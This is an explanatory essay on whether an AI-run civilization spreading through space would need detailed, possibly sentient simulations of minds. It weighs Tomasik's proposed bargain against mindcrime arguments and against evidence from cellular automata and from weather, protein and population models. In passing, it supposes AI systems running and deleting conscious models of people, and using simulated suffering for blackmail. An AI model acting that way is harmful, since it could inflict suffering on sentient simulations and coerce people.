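# How much an expanding AI-run civilization would need detailed simulations of minds

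## The proposed bargain and why an AI might simulate minds

A detailed mind simulation is a computation that reproduces a mind's internal workings step by step, closely enough that the simulation might have experiences. Nobody has yet run one of a human being. Writers on the long-term future are interested in these simulations because a civilization that spread through space and ran largely on artificial intelligence (AI) could have the computing power to run enormous numbers of them. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If even a small fraction of that many minds suffered terribly, their total suffering would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history so far.

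How bad that prospect looks depends on what a person values. People with suffering-focused values prioritise preventing suffering over creating good things. People with growth-oriented values favour expansion into space because they want as many resources as possible used for their ends. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who writes on reducing suffering, has proposed that the two camps make a deal.

### The bargain

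Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, put the chance that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 70%, but advised against trying to stop it. He argued that somebody will keep developing the technology and that those who do will eventually hold most of the world's power, so resistance has only a tiny chance of complete victory. He instead proposed telling expansionists "We'll let you spread into the cosmos" in return for their giving more weight to future suffering. Among other things, he asked them not to spread wildlife to other planets, run simulations in which minds suffer, or build software components that work enough like pain in a brain to count as suffering.

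When two sides care most about different things, both can gain if each gives up something it values little but the other values highly. A fight wastes that opportunity because the winner takes everything, including things it hardly wanted.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) gives a numerical example of a bargain between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to dismantle them to end the suffering they contain. If they fight, each side has an even chance of winning outright. Victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 to each. They could instead agree that the welfarists will remove 60% of the suffering animals while keeping some of every species, starting with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on. The ecologists might find this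 about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side would then get 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

The result depends on diminishing returns. If an agent's payoff is instead the square of the amount of matter it controls, it would rather fight for the total amount, M, than accept half. An even chance of getting everything is worth M²/2 to it, while a guaranteed half is worth only M²/4. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

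Forethought, a research organization that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, applies the same reasoning to digital beings in a more recent essay, *Convergence and Compromise*. The essay argues that a minority who care about the welfare of such beings could bargain for large improvements even if most people care little, provided the improvements require little sacrifice from the majority. Whether simulations meet that condition is an open question, and the answer depends on what an expanding civilization would use simulated minds for.

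### Motives for simulating minds

- **Predicting people.** Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates*, an early essay on AI safety, imagined an AI that lives among humans and searches for the most accurate models of what they do. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that quite mundane tasks call for the same skill: to follow the directions on a toaster oven, a reader has to work out what their writer meant.
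- **Psychology and social science.** Sotala and Gloor credit this one to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that creates simulated humans detailed enough to be conscious. It could place them in various situations to study them and destroy them afterwards. Tomasik extends the idea to creatures that never existed, which scientists might simulate to explore the space of possible minds.
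- **Rehearsing conflicts.** Tomasik expects rival AIs to play out many hypothetical battles before they choose a move.
- **Re-running evolution.** Tomasik proposed this as well, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that such runs could yield scientific information about the history of life.
- **Estimating what other civilizations are like.** All of these authors raise it in some form. Arbital's version includes an AI that considers whether aliens might be simulating it.
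- **Choosing successors.** Arbital also describes an AI that weighs changes to its own design by running, and then deleting, conscious versions of itself.

Most of these motives would arise under almost any final goal. Tomasik uses the paperclip maximizer, a standard example of an AI that cares only about making paperclips. He argues that even this AI would have reason to do science, possibly including experiments on sentient creatures.

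Some other uses have nothing to do with learning. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* also mentions blackmail and creating simulated observers to make outsiders unsure whether they are simulated themselves. Sotala and Gloor add games populated by sentient characters who exist for players to hurt. A simpler model would not work for a blackmailer, whose victim cares about the suffering itself. But banning such blackmail would not hinder science or planning, and growth-oriented parties have their own reason to want a ban, since Forethought regards threats as a main danger to any bargaining between value systems. There may be a substitute for entertainment. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that well-off digital actors could play characters in pain, as human actors do.

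All of this is conjecture about what a far more capable civilization would find useful, and it could be wrong even about the best-known case, a civilization's simulations of its own evolutionary history. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, argued that at least one of three propositions is true, one of which is that advanced civilizations are extremely unlikely to run a significant number of such simulations.

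### The mindcrime argument

Mindcrime is Bostrom's term for moral harm done inside an AI's computations, for example by running and deleting conscious models of people. The worry is that an AI could commit it without cruel intent, just by trying to make accurate predictions.

Yudkowsky uses the history of astronomy to illustrate how prediction can improve when a model's parts correspond to the parts of the thing it models. The first models of the planets, with their cycles and epicycles, did not much resemble the solar system. Later models, based on the laws of gravity, tracked where each planet was from moment to moment, and they were so accurate that astronomers could deduce Neptune's existence from unexplained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Similarly, if an AI looks for the model that best predicts human behaviour, including what people say when asked whether they are conscious,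 it may find one with working counterparts of a person's beliefs, wishes and self-image. That model would say it has subjective experiences for much the same reason that the person does. It could be a person even if it is not the same person as the original.

The number of simulated minds could be very large. Arbital notes that an AI isn't limited to one model per living human. If it is unsure which model of someone is right, it may try many and drop those that the evidence refutes. If the models are people, they die when it drops them. Particle filters, which are already in use, work similarly by running many possible versions of a system and favouring those that fit the observations.

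Arbital also gives the reply that an AI that understood human intelligence in detail would usually be advanced enough to avoid brute force. For example, it might need to predict whether a stranger will accept an offer without knowing the stranger's age, mood or savings. It could run a separate simulation of the stranger for every combination. An efficient predictor would instead keep a probability for each unknown and calculate how those probabilities affect the answer, without simulating any definite person from start to finish. An actuary similarly prices a policy without imagining any particular customer.

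This may not be enough to avoid simulating persons, because a model of a range of possible humans could still contain enough person-like computation to be conscious. Yudkowsky objects that a part of the model labelled "abstract" still exists and interacts with the other parts, and that nobody knows that such a system cannot be sentient. Arbital adds that with infinite computing power, the best models of humans would almost certainly involve simulating many versions of them, and that a superintelligence would have a great deal of computing power.

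That last argument is a poor guide to what a civilization would do in practice. With infinite computing power, simulation takes nothing away from other uses, so even a worthless gain in accuracy justifies it. A real civilization, however large, has other uses for its computers. The planetary example can also be used against the argument, because the Uranus in those calculations was, as Yudkowsky says, a simplified one. To predict its orbit, astronomers needed little more than masses, positions and velocities, and could leave out its weather and chemistry.

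In the discussion below the Arbital entry, one critic thought that an AI could avoid mindcrime. The critic argued that an AI with even a primitive grasp of Yudkowsky's views could rule out literally simulating him, and that it could ask about doubtful cases or avoid them, as long as this took few resources compared with the rest of the project. Yudkowsky answered that the AI may be unable to work out which thoughts are mindcrime without committing some, because doing so requires a deep understanding of people. The two differ mainly over how much of that understanding an AI could acquire without simulating anybody, but the bargain depends on the critic's condition that avoiding mindcrime takes relatively few resources.

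### Fidelity, computing cost and sentience

A model's fidelity (how closely it matches its target), the computing power it needs and its sentience can vary independently, though they are easy to conflate. A weather model may run on a supercomputer for hours without containing anything like a mind. A simulated person who resembles nobody who ever lived has no fidelity to any individual but might be fully sentient.

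Fidelity can also mean matching either a system's outputs or its inner steps. A learned substitute is a model trained on data to reproduce the outputs of a detailed simulation or a real system without running its inner steps. It can match those outputs very well even when its internal workings are very different from the original's.

Bostrom and Shulman offer some propositions, very tentatively, about how these properties connect:

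- A sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious.
- Some AIs with architectures quite different from brains could be conscious as well, so a mind does not have to copy a brain.
- Significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity. Heavy computing is therefore necessary for a rich mental life, though the weather model shows that it is not sufficient.

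All this depends on substrate independence, the view that a mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons, which Bostrom called a common assumption in the philosophy of mind. Anyone who rejects it has little reason to fear suffering in computer simulations and would expect a ban to protect nobody.

The bargain depends mostly on how detailed a simulation can be before it becomes sentient, because detail makes simulations more useful but sentience makes them objectionable. If experience requires something close to the full detail of a brain, a civilization could safely make do with coarse-grained models, which drop most of a system's internal detail and keep only what is needed to answer certain questions about it. Yudkowsky asks, however, whether a human mind is the simplest mind that can be sentient. If much simpler minds can be, some fairly crude models of people might be sentient too, and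 the civilization would give up more by accepting the bargain.

### How wide a ban

Tomasik asks for safeguards but doesn't specify their wording. One option is a simulation ban, an agreed rule against running certain mind simulations, which could have any of three scopes.

| Form | What it forbids | What it still allows | What an inspector has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Simulations of suffering minds | Simulations of contented or neutral minds | Whether the mind is sentient, and how it feels |
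| Middle | Simulations of all sentient minds | Detailed simulations that turn out to lack experience | Whether the mind is sentient |
| Wide | Every detailed mind simulation, sentient or not | Models too coarse to have experiences | How closely the program follows the workings of a mind |

The narrow form restricts expansionists the least but is the hardest to inspect, because the inspector needs a theory of suffering as well as a theory of consciousness. Under the wide form, the inspector can avoid most of the philosophical questions and examine how the program works. Some people with growth-oriented values want to expand in order to fill space with happy digital minds. The middle form would forbid this unless it exempted minds created for their own sake.

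Proposals close to both ends already exist. Arbital describes a limited AI that would model other minds only with a narrow class of agent models that its designers felt fairly sure were not sentient. That is nearly the wide form. The same entry considers an AI that runs some simulated people but keeps them happy, or at least free of suffering, and stores them instead of deleting them. Tomasik's essay on trade describes a softer arrangement, in which a robotics company may use a painful training algorithm only after showing an ethics committee a clear need.

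Any of these rules would have to apply where no present law does. Bostrom and Shulman accept that regulators may need to monitor harms within an AI's private thought, and they suggest a digital inspector that reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of everything else. Enforcing rules over long distances is harder. Tomasik asks what would stop those in a remote galaxy from destroying the inspectors sent there, and concludes that the easiest time to settle terms is before the first probes leave.

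### The nonperson predicate

Anyone enforcing a ban needs a way to tell which computations might be people. Yudkowsky proposes a test called a nonperson predicate, which doesn't require a complete theory of consciousness. The test returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It may return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person. Several such tests can be used together, and a computation is safe to run if any one of them clears it.

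A test that meets this definition is easy to write. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Nonperson predicate*, gives the example "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person", which is safe but useless. A practical test must also clear enough programs to build a capable AI, including models of human beings good enough for the work at hand. Yudkowsky admitted in his original essay that he had no nontrivial predicate to offer.

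Arbital explains why such a test is hard to find. Approving whole categories of program does not work. A rule that gravitational simulations are always safe would fail if someone built a gravitational system so large that it encoded a computer, which in turn encoded a person. Blocking the obvious ways of modelling humans is also risky, because the next best method an AI finds is unusually likely to be a person in a form the block does not cover. A commenter on the entry pointed out that the test must not run the program to see how it behaves, because by then the harm has happened.

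A test for persons is also too narrow for the bargain. Tomasik's fears include simulated wild animals that die painfully soon after birth, and such a test might clear all of them. A middle-width ban would need a stricter test, for sentience of any kind. That test would return "don't know" more often, and whenever it did so for a harmless model, the expansionists would give up a useful tool without preventing any suffering.

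### A test for each case

Working out how much they give up requires asking, for each use, what there is to learn, what a coarser model already provides, and what detail adds. The added value of detail is how much better a decision turns out when a detailed simulation replaces the best coarse-grained model, so accuracy counts only to the extent that it changes what somebody does.

Suppose an AI orders grain for a city, and each ship carries 10,000 tonnes. Sales records give a forecast of between 52,000 and 54,000 tonnes. A simulation of every resident, including their moods and appetites, narrows this to 53,100. The AI orders six ships either way, so the simulation adds no value. If the records had given a forecast of between 49,000 and 51,000 tonnes, the right order might have been five ships or six, and the simulation could have prevented a wasted voyage or a shortage. Even then, it would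 be worth no more than the loss it prevented, and the AI would have to weigh that against the cost of the computing.

The comparison has to use the best coarse model the civilization could build, including learned substitutes, not today's models. A civilization able to simulate a city's residents one by one would also forecast sales far better than any grain merchant can now.

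## Systems without minds: cellular automata, weather and proteins

Weather forecasters and biochemists already choose between detailed simulations and substitutes that need less computation, and they can check both against real storms and molecules. Nothing they simulate has a mind, so no form of the simulation ban would restrict them. Their work lets us examine what the extra detail adds before considering any moral question.

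A basic question in this work is whether you can predict what a system will do without running it step by step. To find where a clock's hour hand will point in 1,000 hours, for example, you can divide 1,000 by 12 and move the hand forward by the remainder, 4 hours, without following it through 83 full turns. Other systems seem to have no such shortcut.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, studied this question with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change in steps, all following the same rule. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row and each holds a 0 or a 1. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of 0s and 1s, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them from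 0 to 255.

Under some rules, a cellular automaton's row of cells soon stops changing or starts repeating. Under others, it looks random or contains moving structures that collide in complicated ways. Wolfram conjectured that most of the complicated rules are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no way to find the row's state after a million steps without running all million steps or doing an equivalent amount of computing. He also argued that irreducible systems are common in nature, and that this is why physicists struggle with complex systems. If people are irreducible too, an AI might have to simulate a person to predict exactly what they would do.

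It is hard to prove that a particular system is irreducible. The best-known case is rule 110, which can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right starting row, so no algorithm can answer every question about what it will eventually do. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules they knew to be proven irreducible. The definition of irreducibility is also somewhat loose, since there is no standard way to compare the work done by different kinds of computer.

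### Exact coarse-grained versions

Irreducibility is a barrier to predicting everything about a system, but people rarely want to predict everything. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives the example of a vase that falls and shatters. A physicist could describe how cracks spread through a network of countless molecules, but the owner only needs to know that the cat knocked the vase off the shelf.

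Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether cellular automata, including irreducible ones, have simpler versions that answer such coarse questions. They divided the row into blocks of cells and replaced each block with a single new cell, using a translation table that throws some information away. They then looked for a rule that the new cells obey. Such a rule has to satisfy the equation

P(f_A^T(a)) = f_B(P(a))

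Here a is any starting row, f_A is the original rule, T is the number of steps it runs, P is the translation and f_B is the coarse rule. Running the original rule for T steps and then translating must give the same result as translating first and running the coarse rule for one step. This must hold for every starting row, so the coarse version introduces no errors into the information it keeps.

Rule 128 is simple enough to work through by hand. A cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Six cells in a row, a to f, form the pairs ab, cd and ef. A pair is "on" if it is 11 and "off" otherwise.

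1. After one step, c is 1 only if b, c and d were all 1. Similarly, d is 1 only if c, d and e were.
2. Each further step brings in one more cell on either side. After two steps, c is 1 only if a, b, c, d and e were all 1 at the start, and d is 1 only if b, c, d, e and f were.
3. The pair cd is therefore on after two steps only if all six cells were 1, which means that it and both neighbouring pairs were on.

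This is rule 128 again, with pairs in place of cells. For example, the row 001111111100 becomes 000111111000 after one step and 000011110000 after two. In pairs, it goes from off-on-on-on-on-off to off-off-on-on-off-off, and one step of rule 128 on the pairs gives the same result. The original calculation takes 24 updates (12 cells, twice), while the coarse one takes 6. Since the pairs follow the same rule, they can themselves be paired, and so on. After ten rounds, each block covers 1,024 cells and each step covers 1,024 of the original steps, which cuts the number of updates by a factor of about a million.

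The coarse version does not distinguish 00 from 01 or 10, so it often won't help someone who needs to know the value of a particular cell.

### Two kinds of lost detail

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, so it is a more interesting case than rule 128, which was already predictable. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped rule 146's cells in threes and called a group "on" only if all three cells were 1. These groups obey rule 128, so this very simple rule exactly predicts how the large solid regions in rule 146's seemingly random patterns shrink.

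They distinguish two kinds of detail that a coarse version can drop. Some details make no lasting difference to the original system. With blocks of six cells, for instance, some pairs of starting patterns in rule 146 differ for only a few steps. Other details matter a great deal to the original but never affect the coarse description. Changing a small segment of rule 146's starting row can have effects that spread without limit, yet the groups of three may come out the same. A system can therefore be very sensitive to small changes while some of its large-scale features are not.

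Rule 184 can model one-lane traffic. A 1 is a car, a 0 is empty road, and each car moves forward if the space ahead is free. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the road into pairs of cells and recorded only whether each pair held zero, one or two cars. The resulting three-state automaton shows where traffic is jammed, flowing or absent without tracking individual cars.

### How far the result goes

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and equivalents. Twelve of these look random, but the four in rule 154's group behave fairly simply, so the failures did not exactly match the rules that look complex. They suspected that they had failed only because they lacked computing power. They could check all 65,534 nontrivial ways to translate blocks of four cells into 0s and 1s, but blocks of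 five allow more than four billion.

The count of 240 makes irreducibility look like less of an obstacle than it is, because some of the coarse versions are almost useless. In rule 110, for example, the pattern 01010 can appear in the starting row but never afterwards. If the translation turns 01010 into 1 and every other block of five into 0, the coarse version consists entirely of 0s from the first step on. It is perfectly predictable, but the only information it contains is that 01010 is absent. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledged that this result was trivial and looked for better ones. Other coarse versions of rule 110 keep much more information but save less work. With blocks of 12 cells, they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible block states, or about 28%, by merging them with others. For a different automaton that can also perform any computation, they found a coarse version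 that correctly tracks three kinds of persistent structure, although they had to choose part of the original automaton's rule table themselves.

They also argued that coarse versions are likely to be common, because a system built up from a short local rule has far more large-scale structure than a random one. Grouping cells only in pairs, they found coarse versions of about a third of the 256 rules. A pair of two-state cells is equivalent to one four-state cell, so they tried the same thing on randomly chosen rules for four-state cells and succeeded about once in 16 million attempts. They conjectured, with numerical evidence but no proof, that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale.

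For the bargain, this means irreducibility alone doesn't establish a need for detailed simulation. The need also depends on what the civilization wants to find out and whether a coarse simulation would keep that information.

### When averages fail

Useful models of real systems are rarely exact. Sarjoughian, Boyd and Acevedo (2018), in *Challenge of Achieving Efficient Simulations Through Model Abstraction*, tried to simplify a simulation of Mediterranean vegetation built to study land use in Neolithic Spain. The detailed version follows every plant, and with millions of plants it can take weeks to run on a powerful desktop computer. The coarse version stores only totals and averages for each type of plant in each patch of land. It runs a few to several orders of magnitude faster but keeps only some of the behaviour of interest.

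Growth was easy to simplify because adding a centimetre to every tree's diameter adds a centimetre to the average. Deaths were harder because old trees are more likely to die. Suppose every tree in one stand is 50 years old, while another stand has equal numbers of 10-year-old and 90-year-old trees. Both stands have an average age of 50, but deaths leave the average unchanged in the first and tend to lower it in the second, so the average alone is not enough to predict how it will change. The researchers concluded that no exact coarse version of their model was possible and estimated the survivors' average age statistically instead.

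A modeller could do better by also storing how widely the ages vary, which would still take far less computation than following every tree. There are many intermediate models between a single average and a full simulation, and a detailed simulation has to outperform the best of them to be worth running.

### Chaos and missing data

Even with unlimited computing power, a forecaster needs to know the state a system starts from. In a chaotic system, small errors in that starting state grow exponentially. Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every day, that thermometers are accurate to 0.01°C, and that a forecast becomes useless when it is off by about 10°C. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts ten days. If engineers make the thermometers a thousand times more accurate, it lasts twenty days. A millionfold improvement gives thirty. In general, the number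 of useful days is

log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

Real atmospheric errors don't grow at one constant rate, but the example shows why better data bring such slowly increasing returns.

More detail in the model cannot make up for missing data. A perfect model of the atmosphere that started from the same thermometer readings would still be wrong by 10°C on the tenth day, because it would correctly calculate the future of an atmosphere slightly different from the real one. Extra detail helps only when errors in the model are a significant part of the total error.

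A system can be chaotic without being limited by irreducibility, and irreducible without being limited by chaos. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 is repeatedly doubled, with any whole-number part dropped each time. The result after ten steps can be found directly by multiplying the original number by 1,024 and dropping the whole-number part. Yet the process is chaotic, since an error of a thousandth grows to about the size of the whole range in those ten steps. With rule 110, a programmer who has typed in the starting row knows it perfectly and lacks only a shortcut, so more computing power helps. It doesn't help with the doubled number, because the limit there is how precisely the starting value is known.

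Coarse predictions are often possible in chaotic systems as well. According to *Prediction* (2010), an office contains about 10^25 air molecules, and the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The office's temperature is still easy to predict.

### How learned weather models work

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations of motion to calculate how conditions in each part change over time. The leading model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), is already coarse-grained. Even its high-resolution version has grid points about 9 kilometres apart and represents anything smaller only in summary form.

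A learned weather model is a neural network, a program whose many numerical settings developers adjust until its outputs match a set of examples, in this case past states of the atmosphere and what followed. According to *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), one such model, GraphCast, predicts the weather six hours ahead, then repeatedly uses its latest prediction as the starting point for the next six hours. It makes no explicit use of the equations of motion. Learned models can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, whereas a physics-based system needs a supercomputer.

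Learned weather models are also accurate. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast and two other learned models with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model on weather from 2020. All three had smaller average errors for wind speed at nearly every forecast range, and two of the three had smaller average errors for temperature at most ranges. So on ordinary days, a substitute that doesn't simulate the physics does at least as well as the simulation.

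### Record-breaking weather

Unprecedented weather is a harder test, because a model trained on past weather may fail in conditions beyond any in its training data. It is also the most relevant test for an expanding civilization, which would often want to predict situations nobody has seen.

Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking reversed for record-breaking weather. Their data for 2020 included 162,751 cases in which the temperature at a grid point was higher than in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017. The physics-based model predicted these cases, as well as record cold and wind, more accurately than the learned models at almost every forecast range. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the learned models have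 a structural problem with extrapolation.

Later work in 2026 disputed that interpretation. The three learned models gave a single forecast for each place and time, and they were trained to keep their average error small. Suppose that tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34°C or 42°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38°C, even though that temperature won't occur. If the old record was 40°C, this forecast will miss the new record when the temperature reaches 42°C. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible future instead of an average, so it will sometimes reach 42°C. The ceiling could therefore come from training the models to predict averages rather than from an inability to extrapolate.

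A fairer comparison uses ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, the learned ensembles improved on the physics-based score by 24% and 21%. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ensembles.

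The gap was smaller when the forecasts were compared with readings from 5,778 weather stations: the learned ensembles missed 50–52% of records and the physics-based one missed 62–63%. Results were mixed against a different reconstruction of the year's weather, and the study covers only one year and one variable. Still, it doesn't support the view that learned models break down as soon as the weather leaves the historical range.

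*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles on record heat, cold and wind. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble by 18–34% on record heat and 34–41% on record cold, as measured by a score that penalizes both missed records and false alarms. Three of the four also did better on record wind, but the smallest model did 29% worse. The lead in forecasting heat grew to 55–62% for temperatures far beyond the old records. Much of that larger lead came from avoiding false alarms, since the physics-based ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. Only 28 observations were that extreme, and on those, three of the four learned models scored worse than the physics-based one.

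Which model does better can depend on how forecasts are scored. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored the same set of single forecasts in several ways. One of them was also the lead author of the study that favoured physics. The physics-based model tended to win when they counted only cases in which an extreme event occurred, but learned models generally won under scores that also penalized false alarms. The learned models missed more extremes but raised fewer false alarms.

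The added value of detail could differ between users even when their forecasts are identical. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres might accept many false alarms to avoid missing one heatwave, while an airline deciding whether to cancel flights might not accept so many. Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that a forecast with better scores is not necessarily more valuable for any particular decision.

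### Proteins

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and biologists want to know a protein's shape because it largely determines what the protein does. Molecular dynamics, a detailed way to simulate folding, calculates the forces on every atom, moves the atoms very slightly and repeats. Each step covers one or two femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating a single millisecond takes at least 500 billion steps. Many proteins take a millisecond or longer to fold.

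AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's final shape from its sequence of amino acids without simulating how it folds. It uses patterns learned from shapes that biologists had measured in the laboratory and from comparisons between related proteins. Its predictions are often close to the accuracy of those measurements. For a biologist who only wants to know the folded shape, simulating the movement of every atom would usually take more computation and add little useful information.

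A protein keeps moving after it folds, and a drug may bind to a pocket that is open only some of the time. AlphaFold's standard output is a single shape, so it shows little of this movement. BioEmu, a learned model from Microsoft Research, generates many of the shapes a protein takes and estimates how common each one is. It can produce thousands of samples in an hour on one graphics processor. However, the samples are separate snapshots, and do not show in what order the shapes occur or how long the protein takes to change from one to another. Researchers who need to know how quickly a drug detaches still have a reason to run molecular dynamics.

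Each of these substitutes is useful for a narrower set of questions than the simulation it replaces. That is usually acceptable, because biologists can choose the substitute after they know the question. It is more limiting in exploratory research, when they don't yet know which parts of the process will matter.

### Where the training data come from

Many learned substitutes depend on detailed simulations for their training data, so these successes are only limited evidence that a civilization could do without such simulations.

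BioEmu learned partly from more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular motion, which is on the order of 100 trillion steps. The weather models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with output from a physics-based model to fill gaps in the measurements. Most of them also need a physics-based system to prepare each forecast's starting state, although Wessel and colleagues note that the first models to work directly from observations are appearing. The same researchers found that learned models pick up the biases of their training data.

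The dependence on simulation may be strongest for rare events. In its press release on the study by Zhang and colleagues, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) lists adding simulated extremes to the training data among the possible remedies for poor forecasts of record-breaking events. The learned ensembles' success suggests that this may be less necessary for heat than it first appeared. But where the historical record has few or no examples, simulation is an obvious way to get them.

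A simulation ban could create the same problem for models of minds. If developers could build a good substitute for simulated people only by training it on millions of simulated people, a ban would also prevent them from building the substitute. The narrow form would let developers collect data from simulations of contented minds, but a model trained on that data would have to extrapolate to people in pain or terror, much as a weather model has to extrapolate to record heat. The middle and wide forms would leave developers with observations of real people and any data they could get from models without experiences.

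AlphaFold shows that a model can learn to make predictions from observations, without simulations of the underlying process. Its main training data came from decades of laboratory work on proteins. A civilization that wants to predict human beings would likewise have records of billions of real lives, but it would have no such records of minds that have never existed.

Even where simulated data are indispensable, a limited amount may be enough. Researchers ran BioEmu's training simulations once, and the model can now make any number of predictions without repeating them. If the same approach worked for minds, each substitute would require one batch of detailed simulations, rather than one simulation for every prediction. People with suffering-focused values might still reject the batch, but expansionists would be asking them to accept far fewer simulations.

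### What is different about minds

Meteorologists know which coarse quantities to track. They get most of the information they need from temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, and physicists worked out how these affect one another long before there were computers. Nobody has a comparable list for a mind. One may exist, but having such a list for the weather is no evidence that it does.

Small details may also matter more in minds. In rule 146, some changes spread through the whole row without altering the coarse description. But remembering one remark at the right moment might decide whether a person accepts a job, which is a coarse fact that somebody would want to predict. We would have to test how well simple models predict human lives rather than infer it from the success of weather models.

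Weather forecasters can also check their predictions every day, so they can find out within a week that a model underestimates heatwaves and correct it. A civilization that replaced simulated aliens with a coarse-grained model of aliens might never meet any, and so might never learn what the model had left out. Unlike the atmosphere, people and rival AIs may also change their plans when they learn that someone is predicting them.

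A neural network that predicts storms contains nothing that could suffer, however accurate it becomes. A network that predicts people might contain something that could, because Yudkowsky's worry about accurate models of people also applies to learned substitutes for detailed simulations. Training a network only on what people say and do does not rule this out, because its developers specify the outputs they want, not the inner steps that produce them.

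## Human populations

Insurers have priced life policies since the eighteenth century without simulating any of their customers. They rely on the fact that deaths in a large population follow regular patterns, even when no one can tell which people will die in a given year. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) credits this discovery to John Graunt, who used London's weekly lists of deaths to produce the first life table in 1662. In 1835 Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician, described similar regularities in people's height, weight and strength and, more controversially, in their rates of drunkenness.

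Population totals are easier to predict than individual lives because independent accidents mostly cancel out. Suppose that each of 100,000 people has a 1% chance of dying this year. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31. In 19 years out of 20, the total will fall between about 940 and 1,060. Stauffer points out in *Sociophysics Simulations* that life tables that treat death as random work reasonably well, even though people's decisions about smoking and dieting affect when they die.

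Individual differences don't cancel out when one event affects many people at once, such as a war or an epidemic, or when a result depends on a few people at a particular moment. Dahiya therefore separates stable trends, such as death rates, from transient ones, such as election results, which pollsters have to measure because nobody can deduce them from past regularities. Life tables would therefore do little to help a civilization predict wars and revolutions.

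### Simple agents

An agent-based model is a program in which many simulated individuals follow rules and react to one another. The economist Thomas Schelling published a famous one in 1971. He placed two kinds of agents on a grid and had each move if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. Mixed neighbourhoods became segregated even when the agents had only a slight preference for their own kind. Each agent in this model has only a type, a position and a threshold for moving, with no beliefs or memories.

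Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, describes an equally simple model of a row of restaurants. Each new diner chooses restaurant i with probability

p_i = (n_i + 1)^α / [(n_1 + 1)^α + … + (n_k + 1)^α]

Here n_i is the number of guests already at restaurant i, k is the number of restaurants, and α is how strongly diners favour popular places. Suppose there are two restaurants, one with nine guests and one with four. If α is 1, the next diner picks the busier one with probability 10/15, or 67%. If α is 2, the probability is 100/125, or 80%. Jansson simulated five restaurants, with diners who had no information about the food. When α was 1, the lead changed during the evening, and one restaurant came to dominate only when α was higher.

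Such models are better at explaining patterns than at predicting outcomes. Jansson and Dahiya both stress that the models show only that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern. Real diners might instead crowd into one restaurant because it is better. The model also can't predict which restaurant will fill up, since that depends on what the first few diners happen to do. Stauffer reports the same limit in a model of elections, in which pairs of neighbours who agree win over the people around them. Physicists used it to simulate how votes are spread among candidates in Brazilian elections, but it could not predict how many votes a particular candidate would get.

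Adding more psychology to a model might not improve its predictions. In an experiment that Jansson cites, people listened to new songs, and some could see what other listeners had chosen. Seeing these choices made the songs' popularity more unequal and the success of any one song harder to predict. Even someone with a perfect simulation of every listener would need to know who heard which song first, and who saw them choose it, to predict which songs would succeed. Forecasts of chaotic weather have the same limit, because a better model can't replace missing data about the starting state.

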